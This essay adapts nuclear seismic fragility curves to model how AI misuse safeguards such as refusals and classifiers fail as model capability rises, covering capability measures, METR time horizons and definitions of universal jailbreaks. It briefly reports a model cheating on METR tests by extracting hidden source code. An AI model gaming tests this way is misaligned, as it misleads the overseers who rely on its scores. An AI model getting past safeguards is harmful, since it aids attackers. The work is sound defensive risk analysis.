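# Seismic fragility curves as a template for modelling how AI safeguards fail as model capability rises

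## How seismic risk assessment uses hazard and fragility curves

In nuclear safety engineering, seismic risk assessment uses two curves to estimate how often earthquakes will cause a serious accident at a power plant. A hazard curve gives the yearly frequency with which shaking at the plant's site exceeds each level. A fragility curve gives the probability that a component, such as a pump or a water tank, fails at each level of shaking. Combining the two curves gives the frequency with which earthquakes will break that component. A model of how the plant's systems depend on one another then combines many such results into a frequency of damage to the reactor core. Since a fragility curve describes how the probability of failure changes with load, it might also describe how the safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) models fail as the models become more capable.

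The method took its present form around 1980. Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980), in *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*, developed it for Oyster Creek, an American plant, as part of a wider study comparing earthquakes with other causes of a radioactive release. They estimated how often the ground would shake at each strength and the chance that each structure or piece of equipment would fail at that strength, then fed both into models of the whole plant. Earlier papers had covered some of this ground, but Kennedy and his co-authors added an estimate of the uncertainty in both the hazard and fragility curves. Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Factor of Safety*, traced fragility curves back to that paper and to a 1983 one by Kaplan and colleagues, and found engineers using them for buildings, bridges and flood defences. Dozens of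 seismic risk assessments of large nuclear plants now exist, according to a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Earthquakes need their own method of risk assessment because they can make many components fail at once. When analysts study ordinary breakdowns, they usually treat component failures as unrelated. If each of two pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts, both fail once in a million, so a spare pump adds a great deal of safety. But an earthquake shakes both pumps at the same moment, along with their wiring and the building around them. Shaking that breaks one pump is quite likely to break the other, so the one-in-a-million figure is far too low. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Probabilistic safety assessment for seismic events* (1993) gives this potential for simultaneous failure as one reason why earthquakes are of particular concern.

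Seismic risk assessment calculates the chance of failure separately for each level of shaking. Fixing the level accounts for the main cause of failure that the two pumps share, so it is more reasonable to treat the remaining causes as independent, although identical pumps on identical bolts will still tend to fail together. The method therefore needs a measure of shaking, the frequency of each level, and the chance of failure at that level.

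### The hazard curve

The usual measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, the greatest acceleration the ground reaches during an earthquake, in units of gravity (g). To draw a site's hazard curve, seismologists identify the faults and regions that could produce earthquakes, and use historical catalogues and geological traces to estimate how often each produces one of a given size. They then model how the shaking weakens with distance and how the local soil alters it.

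At an invented site, shaking exceeds 0.1 g on average once in 1,000 years, 0.3 g once in 10,000 years, 0.5 g three times in 100,000 years, 0.7 g once in 100,000 years and 1.0 g three times in a million years. Nobody has monitored any site for that long. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Seismic Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) lists heavy extrapolation from short earthquake records among the limitations of current methods, and notes that a study to the highest standard can take many years. Experts draw different hazard curves from the same records, so the result is normally a set of weighted curves.

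In *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants*, Ellingwood (1994) reworked the assessments of three American plants to see which assumptions mattered. Changing the details of the fragility curves changed the average accident probabilities by a factor of two or less. Changing the hazard curves had a far larger effect, and once he counted all the uncertainties, an estimate of core damage probability could span three orders of magnitude. The hazard curve is therefore likely to be the hard part for anyone who borrows the method.

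### The fragility curve

Most seismic studies give the fragility curve one particular shape:

F(a) = Φ( ln(a / Am) / beta )

Here a is the ground acceleration and F(a) is the probability that the component fails at that acceleration. Am is the median capacity, the acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing. Beta is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the capacity. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The smaller beta is, the more steeply the curve rises around Am.

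The formula assumes that a component has a capacity, the greatest acceleration it can survive, which the analyst knows only as a probability distribution. *F(a)* is the probability that this capacity is below *a*. The distribution is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) mainly because engineers calculate a capacity by multiplying many factors, and products of many independent factors tend toward that shape. The curve fits poorly at very low accelerations, where it gives a tiny chance of failure even though real equipment has some minimum strength.

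Beta has two parts, and Kennedy and colleagues were mainly concerned with keeping them separate. Beta R represents randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in rhythm and duration, so one may break a tank that the other leaves intact, and more study of the tank will not remove that variation. Beta U represents lack of knowledge, which can come from an approximate structural model or from using test data on a similar component by another manufacturer. Better analysis could in principle reduce it. Analysts do not always classify sources of variation the same way. In 1980 Kennedy and colleagues counted variation in material strength toward beta R, while the IAEA guide puts it under uncertainty and calls the whole distinction "at its root, an artificial one". The distinction is still useful because it shows how much of the total uncertainty further study could reduce.

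In the standard model, beta U represents uncertainty only in the median capacity. The analyst treats the curve's steepness, set by beta R, as known, which produces a family of curves with the same steepness at different positions along the acceleration axis. Ellingwood points out that some of the curves would cross if beta R were uncertain too.

Another invented example is a water storage tank with an estimated median capacity of 0.7 g, a beta R of 0.20 and a beta U of 0.30. The analyst has 90% confidence that the true median lies between 0.43 g and 1.15 g (0.7 divided or multiplied by e raised to 1.645 × 0.30). At a ground acceleration of 0.6 g, the chance of failure is 22% on the middle curve, 96% on the pessimistic edge of the 90% band and well under 1% on the optimistic edge. Engineers also use the pessimistic edge to get a single cautious figure, the HCLPF (high confidence of low probability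 of failure), which is the load at which they are 95% confident that the failure probability is below 5%.

Often an analyst wants one curve instead of a family. The composite curve keeps the same median and merges the two betas. Because the random part and the unknown part multiply the capacity, their logarithms add, and for independent quantities the squares of the spreads add as well:

composite beta = √(beta R² + beta U²) = √(0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.36

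This composite beta is a typical size. *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Salmon and Whittaker, 2015) quotes industry guidance that puts composite betas for components between 0.3 and 0.5. The composite curve is the average of the family of curves, weighted by how plausible each one is. It gives the tank a 33% probability of failure at 0.6 g, compared with 22% on the middle curve. The lack of knowledge measured by beta U raises the estimate at any ground acceleration below the median capacity.

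### Joining the two curves

To get a yearly frequency of failure, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each level of shaking by the chance of failure at that level and adds up the products. With H(a) for the hazard curve, the sum becomes an integral:

yearly failure frequency = ∫ F(a) × (−dH/da) da

The minus sign is there because H falls as a rises. The slope of the hazard curve gives the frequency of shaking close to a, rather than anywhere above it.

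Instead of integrating, many plant studies divide the range of accelerations into bins and treat each bin as a separate kind of earthquake with its own frequency. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts the usual number of bins at about 7 to 20, and notes that the approach lets analysts reuse the plant model and software they already have for ordinary breakdowns. In this example, five bins keep the calculation short enough to do by hand. Each bin's frequency is the difference between neighbouring points on the invented hazard curve. For instance, shaking exceeds 0.3 g 100 times in a million years and 0.5 g 30 times, so it peaks between the two 70 times, or 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year. One acceleration near the middle represents each bin.

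| Ground acceleration | Stand-in value | Earthquakes per million years | Chance the tank fails | Tank failures per million years | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 0.2 g | 900 | 0.00026 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 g | 0.4 g | 70 | 0.060 | 4.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 g | 0.6 g | 20 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 35% |
| 0.7 to 1.0 g | 0.85 g | 7 | 0.70 | 4.9 | 26% |
| above 1.0 g | 1.2 g | 3 | 0.93 | 2.8 | 15% |
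| Total | | 1,000 | | 18.9 | |

For the 0.4 g row, ln(0.4 / 0.7) is −0.56. Dividing by 0.36 gives −1.55, and applying Φ gives 0.060. Seventy earthquakes times 0.060 is 4.2 failures. The total across all rows is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ failures a year, or one about every 53,000 years.

The weakest bin contains nine tenths of the earthquakes but contributes about one hundredth of the failures. The most violent shaking nearly always destroys the tank but hardly ever happens. The 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85 g bins contribute 84% of the total, with the peak at 0.6 g, somewhat below the tank's median capacity. Real studies show a similar pattern. Ellingwood cites several in which most of the core damage probability came from shaking two to four times as strong as the plant's design earthquake, although in others as much as a fifth came from earthquakes below the design level. Under the IAEA guide, if the contributions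 are still rising in the highest bin, the analyst must add a stronger one. The tank needs no stronger bin, because its contributions fall on both sides of 0.6 g.

Five bins are too few for serious work. Because the chance of failure rises with acceleration, using the lower edge of every bin underestimates the failure rate and using the upper edge overestimates it. For the tank, the two estimates are 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with the higher one counting every earthquake above 1.0 g as a certain failure. This fourfold difference comes from the bins alone, so it is better to use twenty bins or the integral.

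Lack of knowledge about the tank matters more. If the calculation uses the pessimistic edge of the family of fragility curves instead of the composite curve, the tank fails 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. On the optimistic edge it fails 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, about 24 times less often. The earthquakes and the tank are the same in both cases, so all of the difference comes from beta U. The composite figure of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ is a fair average, but reporting it alone hides this uncertainty.

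### Where the numbers for a fragility curve come from

Before estimating Am and the betas, an analyst has to decide what counts as failure. A flat-bottomed tank can overturn and buckle its shell, or slide and tear its pipes, or burst near its anchor bolts. Salmon and Whittaker describe the common practice of calculating a capacity for each way of failing and reporting the lowest.

For structures, analysts mostly start from the design calculations. Designers are deliberately cautious, so the analyst estimates how much spare capacity each cautious assumption left. Suppose the designers sized the tank for 0.2 g. The analyst might judge that it is 2.0 times as strong as they assumed, that its ability to bend without breaking contributes a factor of 1.25, and that it responds less to shaking than they assumed, which contributes a factor of 1.4. Multiplying 0.2 g by all three factors gives a median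 capacity of 0.7 g. Each factor is also uncertain. If the three contribute 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 to beta U, then beta U is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.30.

Fragility is harder to calculate for electrical and mechanical equipment, because a relay can malfunction long before anything breaks. Engineers therefore use tests, often on a shake table (a platform that moves like the ground in an earthquake), and records of how similar equipment performed in real earthquakes. Passing a qualification test at some acceleration shows only that the equipment's capacity is higher than that, so passes alone give a lower bound on capacity but not its median. Ellingwood notes that building data from damage surveys after earthquakes generally lack the percentage of buildings damaged, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

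Engineers fill the many remaining gaps with judgement. They walk through the plant looking for loose anchorages and for masonry walls that could fall on something important, and they often find weaknesses that cost little to fix. They set aside plainly rugged equipment and save detailed analysis for the rest. For preliminary screening at the Maine Yankee plant, engineers assumed that beta R and beta U summed to 0.7 for every component. Flood engineers have relied on judgement even more. Schultz and colleagues describe 1991 guidance from the US Army Corps of Engineers under which an engineer picked the water level at which a levee was highly likely to hold (a failure chance of about 15%) and the level at which it was highly likely to fail (about 85%), then drew a straight line between the two. Such estimates can be made without data, but then there is nothing to check them against.

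Ellingwood concluded that the whole procedure "is not robust". Analysts tend to set medians too low and to leave out sources of uncertainty, and he thought the two errors partly cancelled. Seismic risk assessment can use imprecise fragility curves partly because the hazard curve is much less precise. That justification does not apply in a field that uses fragility curves without a hazard curve.

### From ground shaking to model capability

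Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) worry that people will use them to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block suspicious ones) and check who is behind an account. A harm step is something an attacker must achieve to cause harm. In an attack on a company's network, getting a first foothold is one step and moving from there to the valuable machines is another.

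The proposal replaces ground acceleration with a measure of model capability. Each safeguard then gets a curve for the chance that it fails at a given capability, and each harm step gets a curve for the chance that an attacker using a model of that capability succeeds at it. A classifier's median capacity, for instance, would be the capability at which it has an even chance of failing. Nuclear engineers moved away from simply multiplying failure probabilities because an earthquake loads every component at once. The same reasoning supports trying this approach, since a more capable model helps the attacker at every step and tests every safeguard at once. The case is stronger for harm steps than for safeguards, because a more capable model may also be better at spotting disguised requests.

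As of December 2026, no published AI risk model appears to use the term "fragility curve". AI researchers have mostly taken fault trees and event trees from nuclear practice. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure. The closest method to a fragility curve is in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues. They break an attack into steps and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed, given a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability). The answers across several scores form a success curve over capability, though they do not call it one.

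In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) still estimate the probability that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its phases. Each probability is conditional on success in the earlier phases, which makes the multiplication valid, but they also state that their model neglects correlation across stages. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly avoid probabilities and set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Read as a fragility curve, a threshold is a step, with no failures below it and certain failure above it. Schultz and colleagues consider that shape appropriate for components that are brittle and well understood, but AI safeguards are not well understood.

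There is a serious objection to borrowing from nuclear practice at all. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear methods work because engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant fails, and that this does not hold for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. An engineer can list the few ways the tank can fail, but a safeguard can also fail to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A curve fitted only to known attacks will therefore overestimate the safeguard's median capacity.

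## Choosing a capability measure to stand in for ground acceleration

To plot a failure curve for an AI safeguard, an analyst must first choose a capability measure for the horizontal axis. Earthquake engineers face the same kind of choice, because ground motion is recorded as a long, irregular signal and any single number leaves out most of it. They call such a number an intensity measure and judge it by its efficiency and sufficiency. Both tests also work for measures of AI capability.

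### What engineers ask of a measure of shaking

An intensity measure is efficient if a building responds in much the same way to all earthquakes with the same value of that measure. It is sufficient if, given that value, the earthquake's other features, such as its magnitude and distance, add nothing to the prediction. In *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, Luco and Cornell (2007) tested several measures for both properties. They simulated how three buildings that sway fairly slowly would respond to two sets of earthquake records, one ordinary and one from sites close to a fault, and used regression to see how well each measure predicted the sideways shift of the storeys. One of their new measures did relatively well on both tests for all three buildings and both sets of records.

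To calculate efficiency, engineers fit a straight line through the results on logarithmic scales and measure the scatter around it. The formula in GEM's *Efficiency*, a documentation page for the earthquake-risk software OpenQuake, is:

scatter = √( Σ [ln D − ln a − b ln(IM)]² / (N − 2) )

Here D is the building's response to each earthquake, IM is the intensity measure, a and b are fitted constants, and N is the number of earthquakes. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of N, so halving the scatter gives the same precision with a quarter of the computer runs. Scatter also adds to beta R, so an inefficient measure produces a flatter fragility curve.

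Sufficiency is a statement about conditional probability. With M for magnitude and R for distance, it requires that

P(D > d | IM, M, R) = P(D > d | IM)

When this fails, the fragility curve depends on which earthquakes the engineer used. The integral for yearly failure frequency is also wrong, because it applies the same failure probability to every earthquake that reaches a given acceleration.

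Peak ground acceleration does poorly on these tests for many structures because it records a single instant, and a tall building that sways slowly barely responds to one quick jolt. Spectral acceleration, the peak response of a simple oscillator that sways at the building's own natural rate, is usually a better predictor. But a tall building also sways in faster patterns, and a damaged one sways more slowly than an intact one, so Vamvatsikos and Cornell (2005), in *Developing efficient scalar and vector intensity measures for IDA capacity estimation*, developed measures that also include the strength of shaking at other rates. Some were single numbers and others were vectors of two or more numbers. Few measures are perfectly sufficient, so Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, in *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures*, calculated how much more information one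 measure gives than another about a building's response.

Nuclear plant studies often still use peak ground acceleration, because they need one measure for hundreds of components with different natural frequencies. An AI analyst has the same problem, since safeguards and the steps leading to harm must be plotted against the same capability measure.

### Whose capability goes on the axis

A misuse attempt can involve both the model a developer deploys behind safeguards and a second model the attacker uses to write requests that get past those safeguards. The attacker's model may be an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with its own safeguards removed. The curve's horizontal axis could show the capability of the deployed model, the capability of the attacker's model, or the gap between them.

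A hypothetical developer wants two fragility curves, one for the classifier that guards its model and one for the harm step in which an attacker moves from a foothold in a company's network to its valuable machines.

If the horizontal axis measures the deployed model's capability, the curve shows how the classifier's chance of failure changes when the developer puts a stronger model behind it and attackers stay the same. If attackers' tools improve, the whole curve shifts, and new test results will fall consistently above the old one. If the axis instead measures the capability of the attacker's model, the curve shows how the chance of failure changes as attackers' tools improve, but the developer rarely knows what tools attackers have.

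The capability gap between the attacker's model and the developer's model makes most sense as a measure where one model attacks and another defends, because a classifier is a model that the developer can upgrade. It does not work for the harm step, because improving the developer's model does not strengthen the target company's network. If both models improve by the same amount, the gap stays constant but the step gets easier.

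The relevant capability for harm steps is that of whichever model ends up helping the attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either because they got round a closed model's safeguards or because they modified an open-weight model. A success curve based on this assumption describes what happens after the safeguards have failed, so the chance that they fail has to come from a separate curve.

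The most practical common axis is the capability of the deployed model, measured with its safeguards off. The developer can measure it, and it determines how much help an attacker receives once past the safeguards. The analyst then has to make an assumption about the attackers' own tools, record its date, and revisit it.

### Hardest task solved

Murray and his co-authors, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, measure capability by the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve. In the definition their methodology paper gives to experts, the model solves that task more than nine times in ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails at anything harder. This definition requires ranking the tasks by difficulty.

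Researchers ranked the tasks in Cybench, a set of about 40 security puzzles that each require finding a hidden string, by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They call this measure noisy, since some tasks take long only because they are tedious, and the fastest team is not the average one.

BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Reward size turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the 47 tasks in four ways. The model scored each task separately, estimated how long a human would need, repeatedly picked the easiest task left, and repeatedly picked the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in each list and orders the tasks by their totals. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks by hand as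 a check.

Real models do not solve tasks in order of rank. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five vulnerabilities, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To turn these into one position, the team added the ranks, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks starting at rank 1 whose ranks add up to no more than that. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated task 14 as the hardest the agent could solve, although it had failed 12 of the first 14.

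The rule can also give very different models the same score. Since 29, 35 and 41 also add up to 105, a model that solved only those three hard tasks would score the same as one that solved only the easiest 14. An intruder would probably not find the two equally useful, so the score is unlikely to be sufficient.

The scores in this work date from 2025 and are now well behind the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted. It solved 99% of those that the fastest humans finished in under 21 minutes, half of those that took them 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest. The easiest group was therefore already saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. The methodology paper requires a benchmark to be unsaturated, credible to the research community and relevant to the risk, but does not require models with equal scores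 to be equally dangerous.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and k for a fitted steepness, the model's chance of success is

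p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k ln(h / t)))

This is close to the fragility formula. For a fixed task length t, the chance of success rises with the time horizon h along an S-shaped curve centred on t, so t corresponds to the median capacity. Time horizons therefore already provide a success curve for tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

That curve is very flat. The table uses values for Anthropic and OpenAI models that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October 2026. Dividing a model's 50% horizon by its 80% horizon gives the number of times a task's length the 50% horizon must be for the model to have an 80% chance of success. The last column converts that number into the beta of a lognormal curve.

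| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio | Equivalent beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4 h) | 49 min | 6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6 h) | 66 min | 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6 h) | 70 min | 10 | 2.8 |

The water tank in the earlier example had a composite beta of 0.36, and its chance of failure reached 80% at only 1.35 times its median capacity. By this standard, the time horizon is an inefficient measure. Much of the scatter comes from differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For any one harm step, then, much of the spread is uncertainty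 about how hard that step is. This uncertainty belongs in beta U, and testing the step directly would reduce it.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, but that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lognormal fragility curve treats equal ratios as equal steps everywhere on the axis, so it would fit badly across that range. An analyst can avoid this by plotting models on Nguyen and Fithian's estimated difficulty scale. This keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot make a sufficient measure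 insufficient.

The bigger problem in 2026 is saturation. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to about 7 without the publicly available tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves to the same results changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the normal difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

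METR's (2026) June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how widely horizon estimates can vary. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are discarded. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's next round of results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

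### Composite indices and domain evaluations

A composite index merges many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. An index should saturate more slowly than any single test because it can add new benchmarks as models near the top score on old ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the score has no natural unit. A fragility curve doesn't require one, only an axis that puts models in the right order and spaces them consistently.

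Sufficiency is more doubtful. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, the measures that showed a speed-up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their work and a computer can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures from OpenAI and Google on their models' real internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap is expected because company work, like intruding on a real network, is messier than benchmark tasks, and a constant gap would only move a curve's median. But Naam also reports that the gap is growing, so the same index score would correspond to different practical ability in different years.

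Domain evaluations test the dangerous skill more directly. In a cyber range, for example, a model tries to break into a simulated network from start to finish. Such a test should be efficient for the steps it imitates, because it closely resembles the real attack. It is much less informative about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, or even to trick an employee into revealing a password. Ranges are also expensive to build, so there are few difficulty levels, and a model that completes a range in every run gives only a lower bound on its capability.

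### How uneven ability and weak testing distort a curve

AI models are often good at one task and poor at another that people find equally hard. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, even though the same generation of models did well on coding tasks. If the axis shows general software ability, two models at the same point may therefore differ a good deal in how much they help an intruder. This difference scatters the data points on both sides of the fitted curve and makes the estimated beta larger.

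Suppose the step from foothold to valuable machines has a median of 8 hours, measured as a time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, and a beta of 1.0. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table implies a measurement error of roughly 0.6 on the log scale. Combining this with beta in the usual way gives a total beta of √(1.0² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.17. An intruder's chance of success then rises from 8% to 12% with a 2-hour model and falls from 92% to 88% with a 32-hour model.

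Uneven progress across skills can also bias a curve. If developers mainly train on tasks that a computer can check, software ability will rise faster than other skills, such as deceiving people. A curve that predicts success at a phishing step from software ability, fitted to older models, would then overestimate the success of newer ones. This bias shows up as errors that drift in one direction with release date.

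Under-elicitation means that a test misses part of what a model can do, usually because of poor prompts, tools or settings. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, with the standard test software and nearly 100% with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each effort setting. At low effort they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so a single low-effort run with the standard software would have given the model a low score on a test that it can almost complete.

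Under-elicitation places a model too far left on the axis. If a model's true horizon is 8 hours but weak testing puts it at 4, the invented curve gives an intruder a 24% chance of success when the real chance is 50%. The error cancels if the analyst under-measured every model by the same factor, since the curve's median is then too low by that factor. It remains when testing effort varies, for instance when a developer fits the curve to thoroughly tested models and then applies it to a new model after a hurried test. Users also keep finding better prompts and tools after release, so a model's true position can keep moving right.

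Cheating has the opposite effect if it inflates the score, though the ability to exploit a test may also help an intruder. If a model's cyber horizon were as uncertain as GPT-5.6 Sol's software horizon, the invented curve would give a 63% chance of safeguard failure at 11.3 hours and near certainty at 270 hours.

### Checking whether a measure is sufficient

An analyst can test sufficiency by finding models with equal scores and seeing whether safeguards and harm steps fare alike with them. All the models need the same testing effort, and the models in a matched group should differ in other ways, such as developer, release date or training method. For the harm step, the same testers attempt it with each model, safeguards off. For the safeguard, they send the same disguised requests through the same classifier to each model and count how many bring back useful harmful help. The invented developer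 might get these results:

| Model | Software horizon | Cyber horizon | Harm step: successes in 40 attempts | Classifier: failures in 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 h | 6 h | 15 | 14 |
| B | 8 h | 2 h | 4 | 13 |
| C | 3 h | 2 h | 3 | 3 |

Models A and B have equal software horizons, yet testers succeeded at the harm step almost four times as often with A. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck, and the software horizon is not sufficient for this step. Models B and C have equal cyber horizons and nearly equal results, as we would expect if the cyber horizon were sufficient. But forty attempts are too few to confirm this, because the true difference between B and C could still be as large as 15 percentage points.

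The reverse was true of the classifier, which failed about equally often with A and B, but about four times as often with B as with C. A plausible reason is that a generally more able model can understand more heavily disguised requests.

With results from twenty or more models, the analyst can replace matched pairs with regression, as Luco and Cornell did. That means fitting the failure curve over the chosen measure, then checking whether the errors vary with release date, developer or a second measure. For two measures c1 and c2, the curve becomes a surface:

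F(c1, c2) = Φ(b0 + b1 ln c1 + b2 ln c2)

If b2 is close to zero and its uncertainty is small, c1 is sufficient with respect to c2 and the analyst can drop c2. If b2 is clearly different from zero, the analyst needs both measures or a better single one. The safest way to compare the options is on models left out of the fit. A suitable score is the average gain in the log probability assigned to the observed outcomes, which is similar to the relative sufficiency of Jalayer and colleagues.

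The test is weaker for AI than for buildings. An engineer can run a building model under as many earthquake records as time allows, but there are only a few dozen frontier models, and successive models from one developer share data and methods. An analyst who checks many features of so few models will find some apparent effects by chance.

Adding a second measure also greatly increases the work. In the SaferAI study, each expert gave 50 estimates for one attack scenario, covering ten factors at five capability levels. With five levels on each of two measures, there would be 25 combinations, and each expert would have to give 250 estimates. The analyst would also have to forecast both measures jointly.

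For the invented developer, the cyber horizon alone is a reasonable compromise. It predicts the harm step well, and the classifier's curve can have a larger beta to cover failure rates of both 1.5% and 6.5% at a 2-hour horizon.

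## Drawing failure curves for misuse safeguards

The hypothetical developer tested its classifier by sending 200 disguised requests and counting how many got harmful help. That failure rate is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who gets one useful answer in fifty usually cannot accomplish much. The analyst therefore has to define failure before drawing a curve, as the engineer did for the water tank.

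### What counts as failure

Under the loosest definition, a safeguard fails whenever a single request gets a harmful answer. The security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of such a failure per attempt. For requests about biological weapons, its November 2026 figures are 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A stricter definition requires a method that works reliably across a class of requests, which testers call a universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. A universal jailbreak is closer to what a serious attacker needs, because building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many questions over days or weeks.

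Testers choose different thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a test of Anthropic's classifiers, used eight target queries and counted an answer if it scored at least half as high as one from the model without safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' models for the non-profit FAR.AI, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

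The grader's errors also affect the result. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold on average. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, as they acknowledge.

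There is no standard for making these choices. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should strengthen as models improve. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they apply and how easy they are to use.

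Clymer and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by defining E(r) as the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. One harmful answer corresponds to r = 1, and reliable help corresponds to an r that covers the whole project. An analyst can draw a failure curve for any r, as long as the curve's label states r.

The hypothetical developer chooses a strict definition of failure. Its classifier counts as failed when a tester finds a method that gets useful help on at least 45 of 60 requests about moving through a company's network. An answer counts as useful if it scores at least half as high as the same model's answer without safeguards.

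### Fixing the attacker's time and skill

A skilled enough attacker with enough time will probably break any safeguard, so a failure probability means little until the analyst specifies both skill and time. The simplest approach is to fix the attacker's skill and plot hours of effort on the horizontal axis, where a seismic fragility curve has shaking intensity. F(t) is then the probability that the attacker breaks the safeguard within t hours. This curve cannot fall, because anyone who has broken the safeguard within 10 hours has also broken it within 20.

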